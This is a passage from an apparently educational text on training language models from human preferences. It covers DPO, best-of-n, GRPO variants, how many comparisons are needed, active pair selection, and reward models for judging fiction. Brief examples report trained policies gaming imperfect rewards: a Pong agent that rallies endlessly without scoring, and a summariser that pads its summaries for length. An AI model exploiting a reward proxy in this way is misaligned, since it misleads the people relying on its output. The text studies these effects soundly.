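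DPO needs no sampling during training, and in 2023 it matched or beat PPO at summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion weights. But it leaves the developer without a separate model to score new outputs. The first term of the rearranged formula can score any output, but the trained policy is already the best policy for that score, so using it to grade the policy's new posters would not improve the policy. Someone has to compare the new posters before DPO can train on them.

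The loss also depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall while both outputs become less probable, as long as the rejected output's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability they lose then goes to outputs that nobody compared.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested what a reward model adds when new comparisons keep arriving. Their policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, wrote sixteen answers to each request, and a rater compared two of them. The reward model learned from that choice and then scored all sixteen, so the policy could also learn from the answers the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The best method they found without a reward model improved on ordinary offline training but was not competitive with this one. The rater was a larger reward model that chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model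 assumes, so the advantage may be larger or smaller with real people.

### Best-of-n: choosing without training

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, which doesn't change the policy. The model produces $n$ outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If $n = 4$ and the model is equally likely to produce each of three posters, ranked A, C, B by score, the user sees A whenever at least one of the four outputs is A. This happens 80% of the time, while the user sees C 19% of the time and B 1%. Only the order of the scores matters, so these percentages would be the same if A led by a hundred points.

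In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) calculated how much best-of-$n$ sampling can achieve. If no two outputs tie, the best of $n$ draws beats one fresh draw with a probability of at most $n/(n+1)$, because the best of all $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be any of them. The limit is 80% for $n = 4$ and 94% for $n = 16$. These are wins by the reward model's scores, which people may disagree with.

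They also showed that the formula researchers had been using for the KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound. For the posters it gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.56. The error can be much larger. With two equally probable outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. Earlier comparisons that relied on it therefore overstated how far best-of-n was from the reference model.

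Best-of-n often matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at the same divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that the two methods become equivalent in the limit under certain conditions. It also cites evidence that the gain in reward grows at most with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain requires about four times the divergence.

The disadvantage is that every request takes the compute of generating $n$ outputs, for as long as people use the model. Selection also often misses rare outputs. A poster with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing among sixteen draws, while training can make it common if the policy produces it often enough during training. Meta combined the two approaches for Llama 2 by training the model on its own best-of-n outputs.

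### Contests within a group

Several recent variants of GRPO compare outputs in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, and count wins as described earlier. An output's reward is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of opponents, so a poster that beats five of its seven rivals and loses to the other two gets 3/7, or 0.43. Pref-GRPO does this for images, and ArenaRL does it for language models that carry out tasks. One strange poster can no longer dominate the update with an extremely high score, because even an output that wins every comparison gets a reward of only 1.

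In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) proves that, on average, these updates raise the policy's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself. This is different from raising the average reward because, as in the Pell Grant example, a contest records which side won but not by how much. In one of Yu's examples, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90% of contests, so training moves towards it, although it loses 1.1 points on average. Ordinary GRPO also favoured the risky action in all 20 of Yu's test runs, because it divides by the standard deviation.

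### Several dimensions instead of one score

Contests still reduce each output to one number. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) keeps three separate scores for each output until the final step. Its method, GPRL, uses the general preference model described earlier to give each output a position on three clock faces. For each face, GPRL averages how well an output does against the rest of its group, then rescales these averages so that all three faces have the same spread. The sum of the three rescaled averages replaces the advantage in GRPO.

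If the faces stood for contrast, layout and originality, and contrast varied ten times as much as the others, a plain sum would reward little except contrast. Rescaling makes it harder for high contrast to make up for a poor layout. The faces don't actually have names. The model learns them from comparisons, and the main experiments weighted them equally, so a trivial quality could count as much as an important one. A controller also tracks each face's share of the variation. When a face's share grows, the controller lowers that face's weight and raises $\beta$.

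The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024, and trained both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 805 requests. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
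|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| GPRL with one dimension | 44.2% | 41.1% |
| GPRL with three dimensions | 56.5% | 48.3% |

GPRL's lead over GRPO is 14.6 points with the correction for length and 7.8 without it. The correction widens the lead because GPRL's answers were about 15% shorter. Part of the lead also comes from timing. The researchers compared the methods at the third pass through the data, when GRPO's results had already peaked and were falling, and a careful developer would have stopped training it sooner. GPRL also led on three other tests, including by 38.0 to 35.4 on WildBench, which uses real users' requests, but AI models judged those tests as well. GPRL is therefore promising, but nobody has yet shown that people prefer its outputs.

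The gain probably does not come from the general preference model's ability to represent cycles. One clock face is enough to represent a cycle, but the version with one face did little better than GRPO. Also, if poster A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by equal margins, averaging gives each poster an advantage of zero.

### One choice, thousands of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a short story takes thousands of them. A reader's choice between two stories doesn't show which tokens made the difference. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so if a story with a brilliant opening and a dreadful ending loses, the update makes both less probable.

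This evens out over many outputs because good openings appear more often in winning stories than in losing ones, but the signal is weak. If an opening raises a story's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, it takes about 400 contests for that difference to stand out clearly from luck. A reward model can easily supply that many results, but it must be sensitive enough to detect the opening's effect.

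PPO uses an extra network to help identify which parts of an output raised or lowered the reward. The network predicts the final reward after each token. If the prediction drops when a story reveals that it was all a dream, PPO attributes the lower reward to that sentence. But *DeepSeekMath* notes that accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn, because the reward model usually scores only the finished output. Another option is to score each step of the work separately, which is easier for a proof than for a story.

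The reward model of Christiano and colleagues scores each moment of a clip, and these scores divide the credit among the moments. Yu tested an alternative that needs no reward model. Eight attempts start from the same situation, and at each step the computer compares what happened from then on in every attempt still running. An action earns credit if the rest of its attempt went better than the others did from that step. A refined version also learns to predict these results from the situations alone and subtracts the prediction, so an action gets no credit for a lucky position.

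Yu ran these methods on a game about landing a spacecraft and on a simulated running robot, with ten runs each. Higher scores are better:

| What the policy learned from | Spacecraft | Running robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of whole attempts | 102 | 1,310 |
| Comparisons from each step onwards | 262 | 1,481 |
| The same, minus the predicted result | 258 | 2,196 |
| A reward model trained on the step comparisons | 205 | 2,371 |

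For the robot, the reward model matched 99% of the comparisons and did about as well as the refined method. For the spacecraft, it matched only 70%, and comparing directly worked better. Stories are probably more like the spacecraft, because a story's quality is not the sum of the quality of its sentences. PPO with the robot's true score reached 4,488, and none of these methods came close. On a third task, a hopping robot, the runs varied too much to rank the methods.

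The comparisons in these tests came from the tasks' built-in scores, so no person had to make them. For written work, a person would have to read and judge many partial drafts. Text makes one part of the method easy, though, because a model can continue the same first page eight times and a reader can then judge only the continuations.

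## How many comparisons does it take, and how can the number be cut?

A developer who trains a model on preferences has to pay for the time people spend making comparisons and for all the outputs the model generates in training. One amount can be much larger than the other. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made them in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The simulation ran much faster than real time, so the practice cost little. Most methods for reducing the number of comparisons use more computation, so they make sense when people's time is the larger expense.

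### Telling a preference from luck

Suppose 55% of the jazz audience prefers poster A to poster B. If a developer asks only ten people, B will win about a quarter of the time. If the audience were evenly split, the share choosing A among $n$ people would fall within about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$ of one half 95% of the time. A result of 55% lies outside this range once $n$ reaches about 384. For any true share $p$, the number is roughly

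$$n \approx \frac{0.96}{(p - 0.5)^2},$$

so halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons.

| Share who prefer A | Comparisons for that share to stand out from chance | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 384 | 783 |
| 60% | 96 | 194 |
| 75% | 15 | 29 |

The middle column gives the minimum number of comparisons. With 384, the developer has only about an even chance of a clear result, because the observed share will be below 55% about half the time. A dependable test takes about twice as many comparisons (last column).

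Small preferences take many comparisons to detect, but they also matter less. If an audience splits 55 to 45 between two posters, choosing the less popular one disappoints only slightly more people than choosing the other.

### Why a reward model needs fewer

Testing every pair this way would be impractical. Eight posters form 28 pairs, so at 96 comparisons per pair, one request would take 2,688 comparisons. After its next update, the policy would produce eight different posters, which would need a new set of comparisons.

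A reward model makes training practical because each comparison also changes its scores for other posters, as in the earlier example of crowded lettering. Suppose people prefer the poster with less cluttered lettering 60% of the time. If 96 people compare the same two posters, the developer learns only about those two. If each person instead compares a different pair, with one cluttered and one uncluttered poster, the developer can't reliably tell which poster people prefer in any single pair, but can see the effect of clutter about as clearly, provided the other differences between the posters average out. The same choices also provide evidence about type size, colour and everything else that varies.

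The number of comparisons then depends on how many qualities the reward model has to learn, rather than on how many posters are possible. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The number of comparisons their method needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one grows roughly as $d^3/\varepsilon^2$. As with a single pair, halving the error quadruples the number.

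Sharing can also make the reward model's scores less accurate. If clutter suits posters for punk concerts but not jazz concerts, comparisons of jazz posters will cause the model to score cluttered punk posters too low, and only comparisons of punk posters can correct this.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues gave the first evidence that deep neural networks could learn from a reasonable number of human comparisons. Their results are now dated because the networks were small and started with no knowledge of the task, but later researchers have kept returning to the same questions about how to collect comparisons.

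Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds each, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer. The policy and the reward model trained at the same time. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rest came from the improving policy, at a rate that fell as training went on.

The researchers used eight simulated robot tasks with built-in scores, which they hid from the learner and used only to check the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies did nearly as well as ones trained on the built-in score. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, which always favoured the clip with the higher score, they did slightly better than those trained on the score. The researchers suggest that the learned reward made the task easier to learn by rewarding behaviour that usually leads to success.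 Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot, for which human comparisons were more useful because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Each human result came from a single run, so luck may explain some of these differences.

Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, and the policies improved on most but often fell short of policies trained on the game score. Each policy played for 50 million steps, of which people saw at most 275,000, or about half a percent. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q\*bert, the policy never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game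 are confusing.

The researchers then taught behaviours that have no built-in score, the best known of which is a backflip. They used 800 comparisons to teach a robot to run on one leg and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with the other cars. They did the labelling for these tasks themselves. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip than the comparisons did.

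The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, training on simulated comparisons, to find out which parts mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The early comparisons had taught the reward model only part of what counts as good play. Comparing single frames instead of clips also gave much worse results for the same number of comparisons.

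To choose which clips people compared, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs the models disagreed on most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that the same rule did no better than random selection and slowed training, so they went back to random pairs.

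Demonstrations helped much more. Starting with a policy trained to imitate an expert typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring, comparisons alone led to no progress. If a policy never does anything good, people can only choose between failures. Language models mostly avoid this problem because they can write passable text before any preference training.

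### Why a story costs more than a clip

Later projects used more comparisons, and each one often took longer:

| Work | Comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2017 | 700 per task | Under an hour |
| Backflip, 2017 | About 900 | Under an hour |
| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 per game | Roughly 5 hours |
| Early RLHF for language models, 2020 to 2022 | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of hours, at a minute each |
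| The Chinese paintings described earlier (a study of judgments, not training) | 45,900 | 108 hours |

The figure for language models comes from *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), but the minute per comparison is a guess. The painting specialists took about 8 seconds per judgment, only about twice as long as the contractors who watched robots.

Text takes much longer to compare than clips. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 8 minutes to read two 1,000-word stories, about 120 times as long as a clip comparison. Christiano and colleagues found that beyond a certain length, the time people took to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame.

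At that speed, 20,000 comparisons would take about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 clip comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25, so they saw little point in reducing the number of comparisons much further. At the same wage, 5,000 story comparisons would cost about $4,800, and skilled readers would charge more.

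All this reading also yields little information, because a choice between two options carries at most one bit, the amount in a yes-or-no answer. Ibarz and colleagues considered comparisons inefficient at a few hundred bits an hour, and someone comparing stories provides at most seven or eight bits an hour.

Cutting stories into short passages would save time, but a passage doesn't show whether the ending works. People probably also disagree more about stories than about whether a robot has fallen over. If they typically split 60 to 40 instead of 75 to 25, detecting the preference takes about six times as many comparisons. Developers can get cheaper labels from upvotes or AI judges, though these may not match what careful readers would choose.

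### Learning from each answer before asking again

In offline training, people compare only outputs of the starting model. They may spend most of their time choosing between bad and mediocre posters, although the trained policy will need feedback on how good posters differ from excellent ones. In online training, people compare the policy's current outputs, so the choices get harder as the policy improves.

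In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how many comparisons this can save. Their offline method collected every comparison first, then trained the reward model and the policy. A periodic method retrained both from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons, using outputs from the latest policy to collect more. An online method adjusted both models after every 64 comparisons. The most efficient method was also online, but it chose which answers to compare as well. It repeats these steps:

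1. The policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 requests. Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks estimates, for every pair, how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the other. The computer selects the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most.
3. The rater chooses between the two answers, once for each request. These 64 choices update the main reward model and then, separately, each network in the ensemble.
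4. The main reward model scores the answers, and the scores update the policy.

The selection in step 2 separates two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose all 100 networks estimate that people would choose poster A over B 50% of the time. They all predict a split audience, so one more answer would add little information. For posters C and D, half the networks estimate 90% and the other half 10%. The average is still 50%, but half of the networks must be badly wrong, and a few answers will show which.

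The networks give different estimates because each starts from different random values and has a second random network, which training never changes, added to its output. Training brings the estimates together only where there are many comparisons. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the size of the reward model because its networks share the large network underneath.

One request was to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a rater's choice could settle which answer was right.

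### The affirmative nudge

Frequent updates create a different problem. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Developers could go back to a version from before the decline or make smaller updates, but both remedies sacrificed performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented the decline with a small change to the number that tells each update how far to raise or lower an answer's probability:

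$$\text{signal} = P(\text{this answer beats the other}) - 0.5 + \epsilon.$$

Without $\epsilon$, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02, they get +0.22 and −0.18. So every answer the policy produces gets a slight push upwards, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge.

The nudge slightly favours the kind of answer the policy already produces. This probably helps with a problem that came up with DPO, where probability taken from losing answers can go to answers nobody has assessed. Over thousands of updates, that could lead the policy towards nonsense. The method also has a KL penalty, but its reference model is a running average of the policy's recent versions instead of a frozen copy of the original. This makes the policy change more slowly without tying it permanently to its starting point.

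### Ten times fewer, or a thousand?

The best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's result with 200,000. The researchers tuned the offline method's settings by trial and error, as they did for the other methods, and chose the best of many saved versions of its policy. This makes the tenfold reduction impressive, although part of it comes from online training rather than from choosing which pairs to compare.

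The researchers also predict a thousandfold saving, with a million comparisons matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{win rate} = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each method's results, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants, and then extended the curves. Their training set had only 200,000 requests, so the prediction for offline training goes 5,000 times beyond the data. A small error in $b$ would change it enormously. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100% under both methods. In the 2024 experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, every method's win rate seemed to level off, which they attributed to the limited size of the reward model.

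In this experiment, a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made every choice instead of a person, and it also measured the final win rates. The results therefore show how quickly a policy can learn the preferences of a consistent rater whose taste doesn't change, but not how much people would like the answers.

The simulator also answered immediately. In batches of 64, 20,000 comparisons take about 313 rounds, and each round must finish before the next starts. If 64 people were always available and each spent 8 minutes per round reading two stories, the reading alone would take about 42 hours. That is manageable, but organising it would be much harder than sending all 20,000 pairs to raters at once.

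### Does it help to choose the pairs?

Results from other experiments are mixed. In the 2024 work, Dwaracherla and colleagues kept a small language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a reward model, which picked the best of 100 answers to each request. Their best method for selecting which answers to compare needed only about a tenth as many comparisons to match the results of 30,000 ordinary ones. Again, a simulator made the choices.

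That method, called double Thompson sampling, picks one network at random from the ensemble and takes the answer it scores highest, then does the same with another network. A rater compares the two answers, so both have some chance of being the best. A rule much like the one in the 2026 work, which picked the pair with the most disagreement, did very well at first but then fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it used comparisons to learn more about answers already known to be poor. It's a little surprising, then, that Asghari and colleagues returned to this rule. This may be because their policy improved during training, so fewer of its sixteen answers were poor and learning about any of them was more likely to be useful.

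Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose choosing pairs whose winner is still undecided, which may not be the pairs whose score difference is most uncertain. For example, the data might put A's lead over B between 1 and 5 points and C's lead over D between −0.2 and 0.6. Zhao and Jun would ask about C and D, because the first range, though wider, is entirely above zero and already shows that people prefer A to B. Their methods needed fewer comparisons than earlier methods on existing preference datasets and synthetic data, and gave better results in best-of-$n$ selection.

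Their aim, however, is to predict the winner of every pair correctly, which may be too strict for reinforcement learning. If C leads D by only 0.1 points, people choose C 52.5% of the time, and confirming C's lead takes about 1,500 comparisons of the pair. Ranking such a close pair wrongly does almost no harm to the policy. Measuring whether A leads B by one point or by five would help more, because the gap affects how strongly training favours A.

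In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) used a simulation to test how much choosing which pairs to compare can reduce the number of comparisons. They gave 100 items hidden scores and tried to recover them from comparisons. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results, and favours pairs with close estimated scores. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. But each item had its own separate score, so a comparison provided no direct evidence about items outside the pair. A reward model that generalises learns more from random pairs, so choosing pairs probably reduces the number of comparisons by less.

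Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained language models of up to 7 billion weights with online DPO, using either random or selected pairs and AI judges as raters. Selecting pairs made almost no difference to win rates and made each round take about 20 times as long. They argue that a modern language model's own answers are varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well.

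Their selection rule differs from the others. It first picks requests for which the model's answers are the most unpredictable, then picks pairs with the largest gap in the rewards that DPO implies. The policy can probably already predict the winner of these pairs, and Zhao and Jun would mostly skip them. A surprising choice on such a pair can teach the model a lot, but such choices should be rare if the model predicts well. So the result counts against this rule more than against selection in general. The rule did help in one case, a harmlessness task on which random pairs sometimes badly damaged the general abilities of a model with 2 billion weights, while selected pairs did not.

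The extra computing time also matters less when people do the comparing. If a round takes one minute of computing with random pairs, adding 20 minutes is a long delay when an AI judge answers in seconds, but not when readers need an hour. Uncertainty estimates that take less computing would help too. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) update such an estimate after each comparison. They report that their method ran faster and needed fewer comparisons than other Bayesian methods on simulated robot tasks.

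Developers can also choose whom to ask. A statistical survey from 2026, which shares the title *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Lambert's textbook, describes methods for choosing the most useful combination of question and rater. A typographer's opinion on lettering may be as useful as several other people's. But if the goal is to please a varied audience, always asking the most informative raters could leave out some tastes.

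### What theory guarantees

Theorists usually measure online learning by its regret, which is the difference between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the current one, added up over all rounds. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the average after 10,000 rounds is a tenth of what it was after 100.

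Some plausible methods do much worse than this. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines methods based on optimism, which favour outputs that might turn out to be much better than a baseline. Suppose the baseline, A, is the best of three posters, but the first comparison is between the other two, B and C. That comparison doesn't show how B and C compare with A, so an optimistic method becomes more likely to pick both of them. The next comparison is then almost certainly between B and C again, which gives no information about A.

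Li and Yan prove that one such method can stay stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. With a largest reward of 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for over 200 million rounds. Always comparing new outputs with the original model's does not solve the problem, because if the original model is poor, the new output nearly always wins and people's answers become too predictable to be informative.

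Their solution is to compare an output from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. They prove that the regret then grows at most in proportion to $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ when $\beta$ is small, and that it no longer depends exponentially on any property of the problem. But the proof covers only a fixed list of outputs for a single request, and the bound grows with the square of the list's length, which would be astronomical for stories. The result is a good reason to avoid certain ways of choosing pairs, but a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons to buy.

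Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cover more general tasks, including ones with long series of actions, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of known features. To reduce waiting, their method collects pairs until they contain enough new information, then sends people a selection all at once, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $T$. In the worst case, no method can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ unless the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $T$, so selection can't guarantee a large reduction on every task. In a test on balancing a pole on a moving cart, selection considerably reduced the number of comparisons without harming performance, but the choices were simulated and the task is one of the easiest in robotics.

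### Comparing groups instead of pairs

Another way to save time is to get more information from each decision. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets people compare whole groups of behaviours. A circular chart shows clips of all the behaviours, with similar ones next to each other. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. Lines on the chart show which clips the user has already compared and which comparisons the computer suggests next.

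The tool turns each decision into several comparisons. If a group of eight clips beats a group of five, the tool produces eight pairs that include every clip at least once. The researchers first tried all 40 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

They tested the tool with ten people who had experience in reinforcement learning. Each spent 21 minutes teaching a one-legged robot to hop forwards with this tool and another 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. These are the averages:

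| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in 21 minutes | 204 | 381 |
| Comparisons that contradicted the true score | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Final score of the robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The groups produced 87% more comparisons and a 61% higher score, but with only ten participants the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Groups led to the better robot in seven of ten cases. Some participants gave more comparisons with the new tool and still ended up with a worse robot. They also found the tool harder to use. FCAI's *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* mentions both this drawback and the small number of test subjects.

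A comparison that comes from a group is probably less informative than one a person makes directly, because eight pairs from one decision are not eight separate judgments. The researchers' simulations support this, since groups did worse than pairs when the computer chose the groups and each method had the same limit on comparisons. Groups did better when a simulated user chose them, but this user could see each group's true average score, which real users cannot. In the main simulations, which had no such limit, groups chosen by the simulated user reached scores 69% higher than pairs did.

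The approach suits work that people can take in at a glance. A designer could sort sixteen poster thumbnails into a crowded group and a clear group, then choose between the groups in a few seconds. Someone comparing two groups of eight stories would have to read all sixteen first.

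## How well does it work for stories and other writing?

Preference feedback was clearly improving summaries by 2020, but the evidence for fiction is newer and more mixed. Reward models can predict fairly well which of two amateur stories Reddit users will vote for, but they are less reliable on stories written by language models, which are the kind they score when used to train a policy.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

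In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained a model to imitate the short summaries that many Reddit users write at the end of their own posts. They then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained a scalar reward model on them, and used PPO with a KL penalty to raise the summarising model's score.

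OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* trained models on people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion weights reached 70%, but this fell to 65% after a correction for length, because people tended to choose longer summaries and the model had learned to write the longest ones allowed. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, which were not part of the comparisons.

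The researchers collected the comparisons carefully. In an earlier project, their labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the trained model's summaries were average too. This time they hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour so they had no reason to rush, explained what they meant by a good summary, and checked the contractors' choices against their own. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

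These models are tiny by today's standards, and the result is now routine. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an open reproduction where models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights outperformed the 1.3-billion-weight model OpenAI had released. OpenAI pointed out a harder problem at the time. People can mostly agree on what a summary is for, but when they want different things, the method doesn't tell developers what to aim for.

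### Turning votes into pairs of stories

Stories take much longer to compare than summaries, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes that readers had already cast. The data comes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts an idea, others write stories based on it, and readers upvote the stories they like. Two stories for the same idea form a pair, and the one with more votes counts as the winner.

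The researchers kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser, so that extra time on the forum could not explain the winner's lead. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, and pairs where the loser had more than three quarters of the winner's votes.

In the pairs that remained, the longer story won 65% of the time. Readers may prefer longer stories, but a reward model could have reached 65% accuracy by counting words. The researchers discarded pairs until winners were shorter than losers as often as they were longer, and by similar amounts. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Stories in the test set averaged about 550 words.

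Filtering the data improved the results. A model trained on the 43,827 pairs that remained did better than two small reward models trained on more pairs with less filtering. One, trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. The other, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no correction for length, reached 70% and gave the longer story the higher score in most cases.

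The votes are still noisy. In the closest pairs, the winner has 14 votes and the loser 10. If 24 readers had each tossed a coin to choose between the two stories, a split at least that uneven would come up more than half the time. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on jokes, an author's reputation and the habits of the forum. No reward model could therefore predict every vote.

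Given this noise, the trained reward models did well. The best scalar model predicted the winner in 78% of test pairs, and the best generative one did about as well. The best AI judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and GPT-4.1 reached 70%. The trained models were much smaller, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 date from early 2025, so newer judges may have closed the gap.

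The researchers also read 50 of the pairs. Winners often had a twist or a good joke, while losers tended to be dry or confusing, or had too many characters for their length. Grammatical mistakes did not usually decide the winner. A separate analysis described each pair by a few readable features. Winning stories more often contained inner reflection and witty dialogue, and losing stories more often contained long explanations of an invented world. Those features alone predicted 61% of the results.

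### A much smaller effect on new stories

Reinforcement learning needs a reward model that works on the policy's own stories, so the researchers tested this too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people compared the stories that the scalar reward model scored highest and lowest. They chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time.

With 400 to 520 judgments, the effect is probably more than luck, but it is small for a comparison between the two extremes of a group of 64. It corresponds to a lead of about a quarter of a point in the Bradley-Terry model.

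The 56.4% is lower than the 78% partly because it measures how often individual readers' choices were matched, while the 78% measures how often a crowd's total vote was predicted. If readers typically split 60 to 40 over two stories, even a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would match only 60% of their choices. Stories by the same language model for the same prompt may also be so similar that readers have little reason to prefer one.

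But the reward model did badly on most other tests. Fein and colleagues tried it on five sets of comparisons from other researchers, mostly of edited drafts and text by language models. It scored 67% on the set whose texts imitate an author's style and between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing would give 50%. It had learned what readers on one forum like in stories by its members, and little of this carried over.

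### Stories without obvious mistakes

Reward models may do well on some tests mainly by spotting errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench to test how well they judge writing when they can't rely on errors. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, written by twenty language models and ranging from poems and fantasy stories to advertisements and product manuals. An automatic check removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and a pair entered the set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

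Four scalar reward models, all built for other purposes, averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and fourteen AI judges averaged 53.9%. Three generative reward models that generate written reasoning before choosing did better, and the best reached 81.8% in English.

The contrast is smaller than it looks from these figures. The 81.8% is one model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the three reasoning models averaged about 65% over both languages. One of the four scalar models was built to grade mathematics, which makes it an odd choice for judging poems. Its English scores also match those of another, much larger model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The best scalar model got 62.6% of the English pairs right, far more than chance would explain.

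Ying and colleagues also report huge differences between genres. On Chinese poetry, one scalar model scored 18% and another scored 82%. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only about 11 poems to judge, and the two models got 2 and 9 right. The larger genres are more informative. On English fiction, the best reasoning model scored 90%, while two of the scalar models scored 34%.

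The pairs are not closely matched for length, either, although the researchers describe them that way. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, because a few very long winners pull up the average. A judge that prefers long texts would still have an advantage on these pairs, whereas LitBench's length correction removed that advantage.

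### One story out of four

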